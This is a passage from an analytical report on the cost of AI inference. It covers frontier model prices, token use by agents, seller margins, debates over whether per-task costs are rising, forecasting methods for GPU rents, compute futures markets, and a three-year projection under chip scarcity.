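Premise 4 is that a frontier task will keep needing the same amount of computation and that sellers will keep the same markup. For a fixed level of performance, both the computation and the markup have tended to fall. But someone who always wants the best model switches to a new one every few months, and each new model may need more computation per task or carry a higher markup.

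### The same score and the best score

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, publishes each model's cost per task on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 60, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was one point behind. Sol cost $1.04 per task and Fable 5 cost about three times as much, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks*.

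OpenAI also sold two smaller versions, Terra and Luna. On 30 July it cut Terra's price by 20 percent and Luna's by 80 percent (OpenAI, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026), but left Sol's unchanged. The last column below applies these cuts to the earlier costs, assuming that each model uses as many tokens as before.

| Model | Score | Cost per task, early July 2026 | Cost per task after 30 July |
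|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | about $3.10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | $1.04 | $1.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 55 | $0.55 | $0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | $0.21 | $0.04 |

Latent Space points out that Luna's score of 51 matches that of the full GPT-5.4, an earlier and larger OpenAI model. That level of performance became 80 percent cheaper in three weeks, while a buyer who needed Sol's score saved nothing. OpenAI credits more efficient software for the drop, which was too fast to come from better chips. It may also have accepted a smaller markup on Luna.

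Gundlach and colleagues found that the two costs have moved in opposite directions over longer periods. Emberson and Roodman tracked the lowest cost of reaching each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and found that the cost of a fixed score fell thirteenfold a year, accounting for the tokens each model uses. For example, an OpenAI model from January 2025 could answer 81 percent of the GPQA Diamond science questions correctly at about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, Luna did so at $0.0004 per question, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*.

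The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest at first, by an average of 66 percent a quarter when a model first reaches the score and 32 percent a quarter two years later. Over a full year, the first rate would cut the cost 75-fold and the second less than fivefold. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up. If so, a buyer at the frontier pays this premium again with every new model, while someone who waits avoids most of it.

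### What frontier tokens cost

A frontier task can become more expensive because the model is larger, because it uses more tokens, or because the seller keeps more of the price. Size and markup both affect the price per token. Recent list prices, per million tokens, show no steady direction:

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $15 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 | $30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 |
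| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |

The GPT-5.6 price comes from a developer forum post, *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, and the GPT-6 price from *PCF All The Way Down* (2026), a research paper that lists what its AI assistance cost. GPT-6 Sol is cheaper than its predecessor, but GPT-6 Astra has replaced it as OpenAI's top model.

The highest prices for AI models have fallen more slowly than the cost of computation. OpenAI's o1 cost $60 per million output tokens in late 2024. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of AI systems that analyse data, used October 2026 list prices, the highest of which was $50 per million output tokens. If the top price had fallen by 33 percent a year, as the cost of computation did, it would have been about $28.

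Outsiders usually can't tell how much of a high token price comes from model size, because companies rarely publish the sizes of their leading closed models. A seller may have doubled the number of active parameters, or it may have doubled its price for a model of the same size, an increase that competition could reverse.

When OpenAI doubled the price per token from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, it argued that the new model's replies were shorter. Yet customers' costs rose by 49 to 92 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is about to become the first profitable AI lab*. The shorter replies therefore lowered bills by only 4 to 25 percent from what they would otherwise have been.

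Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had the same price per token as its predecessor but cost more to use. Its new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can produce up to 47 percent more tokens from the same text. This raised real costs by 12 to 27 percent on requests of more than 2,000 tokens, an increase that a forecaster who followed list prices would have missed.

### How tasks come to use more tokens

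Much of the growth in token use comes from agents, which work through a task in many steps, or turns. At each turn the agent sends the model the whole conversation so far, plus whatever it has just read or done. *The Harness Effect* (2026) adds up the cost of a task with *k* turns:

**cost = sum over the *k* turns of (input price × input tokens + output price × output tokens)**

If each turn adds *m* tokens to the conversation and resends the earlier ones, the first turn sends *m* tokens, the second sends 2*m*, and so on. Over *k* turns, the total input is *m* × *k* × (*k* + 1) ÷ 2 tokens, which grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. In practice, agents can send about 100 input tokens for every output token.

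Sellers charge much less for text the model has already processed, because they can store the results. GPT-6 Sol costs $2.00 per million new input tokens, $2.50 per million if the seller also stores them, and $0.20 per million each time the agent sends stored tokens again. The next table uses these prices, assumes each turn adds 2,000 tokens, and leaves out the cost of output.

| Turns | Input tokens sent | Input cost without storage | Input cost with storage |
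|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110,000 | $0.22 | $0.07 |
| 30 | 930,000 | $1.86 | $0.32 |
| 100 | 10.1 million | $20.20 | $2.48 |

Lengthening a task from 10 turns to 100 makes it 92 times as expensive without storage and about 36 times as expensive with it. Storage cuts the cost of the longest task by almost 90%, but an agent can make that saving only once, so the cost rises again if tasks keep getting longer.

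In *Same Context, Different Agents*, having the model coordinate multiple agents cost 1.7 to 4 times as much per task as using a single agent, depending on the group of models. The choice of model affected cost far more. A single-agent run cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra, about 150 times the 5.5 cents it cost with GLM.

Some of this spending is waste. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that token use on programming tasks varied widely, even between runs of the same task, and that runs with more tokens weren't more likely to succeed. Better agents might therefore do the same work with fewer tokens. Because use varies so much between runs, an average from a small test is a poor basis for a budget.

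### What the seller keeps

The price of a task is the cost of running it divided by (1 − the seller's gross margin), so a high margin strongly affects what users pay:

| Gross margin | Price of a task that costs $0.50 to run |
|---|---|
| 40% | $0.83 |
| 50% | $1.00 |
| 80% | $2.50 |
| 85% | $3.33 |

One outside estimate puts Anthropic's margin at 40 percent in 2025 and probably above 80 percent for Fable in 2026. Raising the margin from 40 to 80 percent triples the price of the same computation. If Fable 5's margin was 80 percent, a task that sold for $3.12 cost Anthropic about 62 cents. At a 40 percent margin, it would have sold for $1.04, the same price as Sol. The higher margin alone could therefore explain why Fable 5 cost three times as much as Sol, but so could a larger model or more tokens.

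Newer reports also point to high margins. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, written after Anthropic filed its share-offering prospectus in October 2026, describes a margin of 85 percent. But The Decoder reported that Anthropic spent 71 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing in the first quarter of 2026 and expected to spend 56 cents in the second. If all of that had gone to serving customers, the margin couldn't have exceeded 29 percent in the first quarter and 44 percent in the second. Training probably explains most of the difference, since it takes a lot of computing and companies usually leave it out of gross margin.

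Developers rely on these margins to pay for training, and the cost of training a frontier model has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. This gives a developer a strong reason to charge high prices while its model is the best. In a chip shortage, chip owners can also take some of the margin by charging higher rents.

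Customers limit how long frontier inference can keep getting more expensive. By August 2026, Fable 5's share of American companies' spending on Anthropic's tools had levelled off at 11 percent, according to 24tv.ua's *Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів*, which draws on Ramp's records of 70,000 businesses. Companies kept it for their hardest work and gave routine tasks to cheaper models. Anthropic later released Opus 5.5, which it says matches Fable 5.1 on much of the work and costs less than Opus 5, according to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* argues that customers have little reason to stay loyal to a seller when something better and cheaper may be weeks or months away.

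### Does the cost of longer reasoning last?

Toby Ord thinks much of the recent progress in AI depends on spending more on each task. His *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* compares this spending with human pay. It uses data from METR, which measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Dividing the model's cost for such a task by the task's length gives an hourly cost. For example, if a two-hour task costs $20 in tokens, the model costs $10 an hour.

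Models get much more expensive near the limit of their ability. In METR's data, GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much ($240 instead of $10). OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at its cheapest and $350 on the longest tasks it could manage, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. o3 fails at half of those long tasks. If each retry were as likely to succeed as the first attempt, the average cost per success would be $700 an hour.

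Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising as models take on longer tasks. He points out that METR's prices for OpenAI's reasoning models were only estimates, so the true costs could be several times lower. He also had data on only a few models and didn't plot their hourly costs against release dates.

Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps, and that each user must pay for those steps again, whereas a developer can spread training costs over all its users. It disagrees about how long the cost stays high. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve about 27 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to solve the same share. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell to about a third.

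Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a given task generally falls five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Epoch AI warns that the decline may slow, because models below some size may never be good at general agent work. Small models trained to imitate larger ones also tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

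Ord and Epoch AI also disagree about whether long reasoning can be replaced by reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. In a chart that OpenAI published with o1, 100 times more reasoning raised the score on a mathematics exam from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. Ord concludes that matching the gain from 100 times more reasoning would take 10,000 times more training. Epoch AI replies that the chart has few points and no numbers on the horizontal axis, and that better training methods can give much larger gains. If Epoch AI is right, developers could pay for more of the improvement once, during training, instead of users paying for it with every task.

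On the cost of tasks, both can be right, because Ord looks at the newest models at launch and Epoch AI at one level of performance as it ages. The practical question is how long users have to wait until AI is as cheap as a person:

| Cost at launch, compared with a person | Wait if cost falls fivefold a year | Wait if cost falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 8 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 17 months | 12 months |
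| 100 times | 34 months | 24 months |

By Ord's figures, o3 was near the first row, at about three times human cost. If each new generation starts there too, the wait stays under a year and doesn't change a long-range forecast much. But if the starting cost rises tenfold, users have to wait another 12 to 17 months. Ord expects the gap between what AI can do and what is affordable to widen in this way.

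Emberson and Roodman's results support Epoch AI on how fast costs fall, at least on benchmarks with short answers. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of record scores rose 3- to 18-fold a year, which supports Ord, but their estimate rests on very few models and measures dollars per benchmark rather than per hour of human work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that this difference matters because a model that does a ten-hour task for ten times the cost of a one-hour task is no more expensive compared with a person. Redwood Research thinks most of the recent progress probably doesn't come from unsustainable spending on inference.

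Longer time horizons alone can't settle the dispute. In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord says he wouldn't be surprised if METR's horizons kept rising, partly because of higher inference spending. A benchmark that ignores cost could then show steady progress even as the work became more expensive. Settling the dispute would still require plotting hourly cost at launch against release date for many models.

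### An attempt to measure the price of completed work

An index of prices per completed task would help test premise 4 across the whole market. Zhu tried to build one by multiplying each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used on a fixed set of tests, then adjusting for capability. The first version of his paper reported that the price per task had stopped falling in 2026 while the price per token kept falling. Whether the price per task rose or fell depended on the time window, so Zhu treated only the gap between the two trends as established, and just barely so.

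He has since withdrawn the result. The revised paper gives three estimates for the task price, which still disagree about the direction. Converted from logarithms to percentages, they are:

| Method and starting month (all end in July 2026) | Yearly change in price per task | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All months together, from April 2025 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| Seven-month windows, from September 2025 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
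| Thirteen-month windows, from March 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

Every interval includes zero, so these data can't show whether completed work became cheaper or more expensive. The main problem is that Zhu's source measured token use only once, in July or August 2026, and he had to apply those counts to earlier months. The index therefore can't show changes in a model's token use during its life. A better test would count tokens for the same tasks every month.

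### How much extra computation cancels the savings

When the price of computation falls 33 percent a year, a dollar buys about 49 percent more of it each year. A frontier task therefore costs the same from year to year if the computation it needs grows by 49 percent a year and the markup doesn't change. With slower growth it gets cheaper, and with faster growth it gets more expensive:

| Yearly growth in computation per task | Cost after one year of a task that costs $1.00 now | Cost after three years |
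|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.67 | $0.30 |
| 25% | $0.84 | $0.59 |
| 49% | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 100% | $1.34 | $2.41 |
| 200% | $2.01 | $8.12 |

Small changes can offset much of the saving from cheaper computation. The new tokenizer in Claude Opus 4.7 raised real costs by 12 to 27 percent, which cancelled about three to seven months of falling computation costs. Raising the seller's margin from 40 to 80 percent would cancel almost three years of them.

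Over the long run, computation per frontier task seems to have grown much faster than 49 percent a year. Ord estimates that over seven years models grew 4,000-fold and tokens per task grew about 100,000-fold, which together imply that computation per task grew about 17-fold a year. This is an upper estimate, because many large models now use only some of their parameters for each token. The tasks also became longer, going from a few seconds of human work to a few hours. If they went from three seconds to three hours, computation per hour of human work still grew about fivefold a year.

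That growth started from models that cost almost nothing to run, so it can't continue for long at today's prices. But even if it slowed from 17-fold to 1.7-fold a year, frontier tasks would get more expensive while computation got cheaper by a third each year. If rents rise instead, even less growth would make tasks more expensive. The rent for an H100 rose 38 percent between October 2025 and March 2026. After a rise like that, a task on the same chip would need 28 percent less computation to cost the same.

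## Making a forecast that allows for scarcity

Projecting a trend gives a single number for a future price. How far the true price will probably be from that number depends on how much prices vary from year to year and on how many years of data the trend rests on. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned this into a formula. In their model, the logarithm of a price changes by the same average amount every year, plus a random shock:

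**ln(price this year) = ln(price last year) + average yearly change + shock**

Shocks don't fade in this model. If a price ends one year 20 percent above its trend, the forecast for every later year starts from that higher level. Suppose a forecaster looks *t* years ahead using *m* years of data, and the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of *s*. The variance of the forecast error is then:

**s² × (t + t²/m)**

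The *t* inside the bracket comes from the new shocks, one for each year. The other term comes from uncertainty about the trend. An average over *m* years has a variance of *s*²/*m*, and projecting it *t* years ahead multiplies that variance by *t*².

Farmer and Lafond collected price or cost histories for 66 technologies, from beer to DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. Starting from past dates, they estimated each trend from the previous five yearly changes, forecast up to 20 years ahead, and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the real outcomes. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by another like it. Once they adjusted for this, the formula matched the errors well. At the longest horizons, prices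 fell slightly more slowly than forecast.

### A short rental series and a long chip series

SemiAnalysis' one-year H100 prices fell from $3.05 to $2.975, $2.575, $2.00, $1.95 and $1.70 in five half-yearly steps up to October 2025. (The figure for the first half of 2024 is the average of two quarters.) The average fall was 21 percent a year, and the shocks around it had a yearly standard deviation of 0.135, or about 14 percent. Farmer and Lafond's series for transistors and DRAM are much longer, covering almost four decades. The table applies the formula to a three-year forecast, with intervals that also allow for the uncertainty in estimating *s* from few observations.

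| Series | Years of data (*m*) | Yearly shock (*s*) | *t* + *t*²/*m* | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 one-year rents | 2.5 | 0.135 | 6.60 | Forecast ÷ 2.1 to × 2.1 |
| H100 rents, if shocks were as large as for transistors | 2.5 | 0.24 | 6.60 | Forecast ÷ 3.7 to × 3.7 |
| Transistors | 37 | 0.24 | 3.24 | Forecast ÷ 2.1 to × 2.1 |
| DRAM | 36 | 0.38 | 3.25 | Forecast ÷ 3.2 to × 3.2 |

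The H100 interval is as wide as the one for transistors, although H100 rents had much smaller shocks. If the shocks were as large as those for transistors, the H100 interval would be 1.8 times as wide on a logarithmic scale. The trend gives an H100 rent of $0.84 in October 2028, with an interval of $0.40 to $1.77 using the measured shocks and $0.23 to $3.14 using the larger ones.

The larger shocks are probably more realistic. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that get cheaper faster also have larger shocks, and their fitted line implies a yearly shock of about 0.20 for a price that falls 21 percent a year. The H100 series may look calm only because it covers one steady decline after a shortage. Even the long series needs a wider interval if good and bad years come in runs. Farmer and Lafond's adjustment for this raises the factor for transistors from 2.1 to 2.5.

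### Why a change in the market breaks the interval

The October 2025 projection for March 2026 was far too low, and adding an error band would not have fixed it. For April 2026, six months ahead, the H100 trend gives $1.51, with a 90 percent interval from $1.21 to $1.89. The actual midpoint was $2.40, and even the bottom of the surveyed range was $2.10. Under the model, the probability of a price of $2.40 or more was about 0.6 percent.

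The formula assumes that future shocks will resemble past ones, but the size of the next shock depends on how many chips are idle, which a price series doesn't record. A larger *s* is a poor remedy because it widens the interval equally in both directions, whereas a shortage pushes rents up and can keep them high until new chips arrive.

Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break, but they found that the breaks in their data weren't large or common enough to make forecasting useless. That is reassuring for the long-run cost of making chips but less so for rents. They dropped 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement, including crude oil and nuclear power, and a forecaster can't know in advance which series will end up in that group. The H100 series up to October 2025 would have passed their test for inclusion. Farmer and Lafond also warn that scarcity could add its own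 trends and fluctuations to some of their series.

### Tying cost to output instead of time

Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft production, relates cost to cumulative output rather than to time. Each time cumulative output doubles, the cost per unit falls by the same percentage. If cumulative output grows at a steady rate, this gives the same forecast as a constant yearly decline. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested both methods on 51 products and technologies and found that the two performed similarly, because output of most of the products and technologies had grown steadily.

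The two forecasts diverge when growth in output changes, as it might in a chip shortage. As a rough illustration, treat the world's AI computing power as cumulative output. If it grows 3.4-fold a year while the cost of computation falls 33 percent a year, each doubling of output cuts the cost by about 20 percent. Suppose growth then slows to 1.68-fold a year, the rate from better chips and new factories alone. Under Wright's law, the cost would fall only 16 percent a year, so after three years it would be 60 percent of today's level instead of 30 percent. Scarcity could therefore slow the decline in cost, in addition to any scarcity rent it adds to the price.

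This result depends on output causing the savings. Lafond and colleagues note that lower prices can also raise output, because customers buy more. Their tests also used the actual figures for later output, which a real forecaster would have to predict. For AI chips, that means predicting memory, wafer and factory capacity, which is about as hard as predicting the price.

### What long contracts imply about later rents

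Renters who sign for several years already put a price on the future. In July 2026 a GB300 cost about $6.75 an hour for one year and about $4.00 for six. A renter who takes the one-year contract spends the same in total, ignoring interest, if the rent over the following five years averages:

**(6 × $4.00 − $6.75) ÷ 5 = $3.45 per GPU-hour**

So these quotes are consistent with rents falling by about half after the first year. They don't prove that anyone expects this, because the owner's cheaper borrowing also lowers the six-year price. Buyers may also pay extra for security, which would raise it. The consulting firm BCG reports that customers had committed to roughly 92 percent of new data-centre capacity before it was built, because running short of computing could cost them more than paying for idle chips. Architect Financial Technologies (2026) says buyers accept longer commitments than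 they want, but it has an interest in that claim because it is setting up an exchange for computing contracts and hopes to sell them an alternative.

### Whether compute futures trade

A futures contract fixes a price today for a later date. Suppose a company will need B200s in June and buys a June contract at $6.00 per GPU-hour. If the rent in June is $8.00, the company receives $2.00 per GPU-hour, which offsets the higher bill. If the rent is $5.00, the company pays $1.00 per GPU-hour. Futures prices for a series of months ahead would give forecasters a public record of what traders will pay for later computing.

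Two large exchange operators announced such contracts in 2026. CME Group (2026) planned to launch futures on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indexes on 5 October, with each contract covering a month's rent. These indexes track on-demand prices, according to CME Group's first announcement in May. CME intends to list contracts up to 36 months ahead, according to Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية*. ICE, the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, plans cash-settled futures on Ornn's index of completed spot rentals.

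Neither set of futures had started trading by the latest reports. Both need approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator. The CFTC asked for public comments in August (PYMNTS, *CFTC Prepares to Draft Rules for Trading Compute Derivatives Contracts*, 2026) and had received more than 100 by late October (Srinivasan, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*, 2026). Campbell's *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported that CME would miss its October launch date, and Newcomer later confirmed that the launch had slipped and that ICE had no approval either. Two other exchanges, Nodal and Architect, were also seeking approval in mid-November (Srinivasan, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*, 2026).

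A few smaller markets exist. *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, questioned the long review when the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reports that Kalshi's prices at one point in 2026 implied a 40 percent chance that a B200 would rent for at least $5.91 that Friday. A bet on Friday's price is little help with a forecast for 2029. Architect Financial Technologies (2026) also runs an exchange in Bermuda that offers perpetual futures on computing to customers outside the United States. These contracts never expire, so they don't set a price for any particular future month.

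Private deals are small. In November a computing marketplace called Hyperbolic bought a customised option on B200 rents. *Hyperbolic executes first customised OTC option to hedge Nvidia B200 GPU rental* (Bulusu, 2026) describes it as the first of its kind. The option covered $5 million of rental income, about a year's rent for 71 chips at that month's median posted price.

### Why a futures price isn't a pure forecast

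Even in a busy futures market, prices could differ from the rents traders expect. Companies that own chips, such as CoreWeave, sell futures to protect themselves from falling rents, while companies that rent chips buy them to protect themselves from rising rents. If the owners want to sell more than the renters want to buy, speculators have to buy the rest, and they'll do so only at a price low enough for them to expect a profit. For example, if everyone expects a rent of $6.00 next year and speculators require a 10 percent return for the risk, the futures price will be about $5.45. If the renters want to buy more than the owners want to sell, the futures price will be above $6.00.

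For goods that traders can store, such as gold, the futures price is mostly today's price plus interest and storage costs, so it contains little information about future prices. Nobody can store a GPU-hour, so compute futures could reveal more about expected prices than gold futures do, once a forecaster allows for the premium that speculators earn.

The choice of index also matters. Al Bayan gives Silicon Data's B200 rent as $5.86 an hour, while Ornn's was $8.77 on 20 October. The dates may differ by a few weeks, but a contract tied to the lower price could be poor protection for a company that pays the higher one. Al Bayan compares these plans with an attempt in 1999 to trade internet bandwidth. Quality and reliability varied too much for traders to agree on a standard product, and the market collapsed along with Enron, the energy company that backed it. In computing, a single company's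 plans can also move the price, because a few AI laboratories account for much of the demand and Nvidia for most of the chips.

Finally, futures on a named chip give the rent for that chip, not the price of computation. A contract for renting an H100 three years from now would price a chip that will by then be about seven years old.

### Gartner's forecast for 2030

In March 2026 the research firm Gartner (2026) predicted that running a model with a trillion parameters would cost providers over 90 percent less in 2030 than in 2025. A 90 percent fall over five years is 37 percent a year:

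**1 − 0.10^(1 ÷ 5) = 0.37**

Gartner's forecast of a 90 percent drop in cost from 2025 to 2030 is close to the hardware trend. At 33 percent a year, cheaper computation alone would lower the cost by 86 percent. Gartner also expects savings from better model designs, busier chips, chips built specially for inference, and moving some work to users' own devices. Together, these need to add only about 6 percent a year to reach 90 percent. Gartner also expects models in 2030 to be up to 100 times as cost-efficient as models of similar size in 2022. If both figures are exact, costs fell tenfold from 2022 to 2025, or 54 percent a year, and the decline will slow to about 37 percent a year through 2030.

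The forecast assumes a fixed model size, so it leaves out savings from smaller models that do the same work and probably overestimates the price of a fixed capability. It also doesn't cover frontier tasks. Gartner says that agents need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot. At a tenth of the cost per token, an agent's task in 2030 would cost between half and three times as much as a chatbot's task in 2025. Gartner expects total spending on inference to rise, and doesn't expect providers to pass on all their savings.

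The forecast has separate scenarios for cutting-edge chips and for a representative mix of available chips, and costs are considerably higher for the mix. This gap matters to renters mainly in a shortage, when competition from new chips no longer holds down the rent on old ones. If half of a provider's computation costs $0.30 a unit on new chips and the other half costs $0.50 a unit on old ones, the average is $0.40, a third more than a forecast based on the newest chips would give.

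### A three-year projection

The following projection shows how much scarcity could matter. Every input is an assumption. Today's price of computation is $0.50 per unit, and a task needs one unit, as for the older chip in the first section's example. The buyer runs the model itself, so it pays no markup. The price of computation follows one of three paths:

| Assumed path | Calculation | Price after three years (today = 1) |
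|---|---|---|
| Trend: falls 33% a year | 0.67³ | 0.30 |
| Temporary scarcity: rises 40% for a year, then follows the trend | 1.40 × 0.67² | 0.63 |
| Lasting scarcity: stays the same | – | 1.00 |

Today, $1 million spent on renting pays for 2 million tasks, and 25 owned chips complete 876,000 tasks a year. Three years later, the numbers of tasks, in millions, would be:

| Assumed computation per task | $1 million, trend | $1 million, temporary scarcity | $1 million, lasting scarcity | 25 owned chips, per year |
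|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by two-thirds a year | 180 | 86 | 54 | 23.7 |
| Stays the same | 6.7 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Grows 50% a year | 2.0 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Doubles every year | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

The first row is close to the rate at which better algorithms have reduced the computation needed for a fixed level of capability. A buyer who stays at that level gets 27 times as many tasks for the same money even if the price of computation never falls. The bottom two rows are for buyers who keep moving to the newest and most demanding models. If computation per task doubles every year, these buyers get less than half as many tasks for the same money as they do today, even if the price of computation follows the trend.

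Scarcity changes the result by at most a factor of 3.3. The change in computation per task has a larger effect, changing the result by a factor of 8 between the second row and the last, and by a factor of 216 over the whole table. A forecaster who studies only rents therefore addresses only the smaller source of uncertainty.

The last column is the same on all three paths, since rents don't affect how much work owned chips do. It assumes that the chips keep working and that the new models fit in their memory, which is doubtful if those models are much larger. Renting the same amount of computation costs $438,000 a year today. After three years it would cost $131,000 on the trend, $276,000 after temporary scarcity and still $438,000 under lasting scarcity. Buying chips therefore insures against a shortage, at a cost to the buyer if the trend returns.

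### From scenarios to a forecast

A forecaster can adapt this projection to a real case in four steps:

1. Name the quantity, the buyer and the contract.
2. Separate today's price into user cost and scarcity rent.
3. Set a date by which supply should catch up with demand.
4. Report a range, with the assumption behind each end.

The choice of price series in the first step can determine the forecast. BCG reports that H100 rents fell from a peak of around $8 an hour in early 2024 to $1.96 in late 2025, a fall of more than half each year. The one-year contract price fell by about 24 percent a year over roughly the same period. Taking the trend from one series and the starting price from the other would produce a forecast that applies to no buyer.

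The second and third steps replace a single trend with two parts:

**future price = user cost today × (1 − yearly fall)^years + scarcity rent at that date**

Suppose a start-up rented H100s on a one-year contract in April 2026 at $2.40 an hour and wants to know what the same work will cost in April 2029. If owners expected rents to fall 25 percent a year, the user cost of that work on new GB300s was about $1.65, and the other $0.75 of the price was scarcity rent. If user cost does fall 25 percent a year, it will be $0.70 by 2029.

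| Assumption about April 2029 | Cost of an H100-hour's work |
|---|---|
| Supply has caught up | $0.70 |
| Scarcity rent is still $0.75 | $1.45 |
| Scarcity rent has grown enough to cancel the whole saving | $2.40 |

Projecting the full $2.40 down by 25 percent a year gives $1.01, which is too high if the shortage ends and too low if it continues.

The date when supply will catch up with demand is the hardest input to estimate, and here it determines the forecast. TrendForce expects memory prices to start falling in early 2028, while SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030. April 2029 falls between those dates, so the start-up could reasonably plan for $0.70 to $1.45 and check that it could survive $2.40. If unsold servers and shorter delivery times appear before then, it should move its estimate towards the lower end of the range. A glut could temporarily push the price below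 $0.70.

When a forecast has to be a single number, averaging prices and averaging task counts give different results. Suppose a forecaster gives the trend and temporary scarcity a 40 percent chance each and lasting scarcity 20 percent. The average price of computation after three years is 0.57 of today's, at which $1 million would pay for 3.5 million tasks if computation per task stays the same. But the average number of tasks across the three cases is 4.3 million, because a fall in price adds more tasks than an equal rise removes. Someone planning capacity needs the average number of tasks, while someone budgeting for a fixed number of tasks needs the average price.
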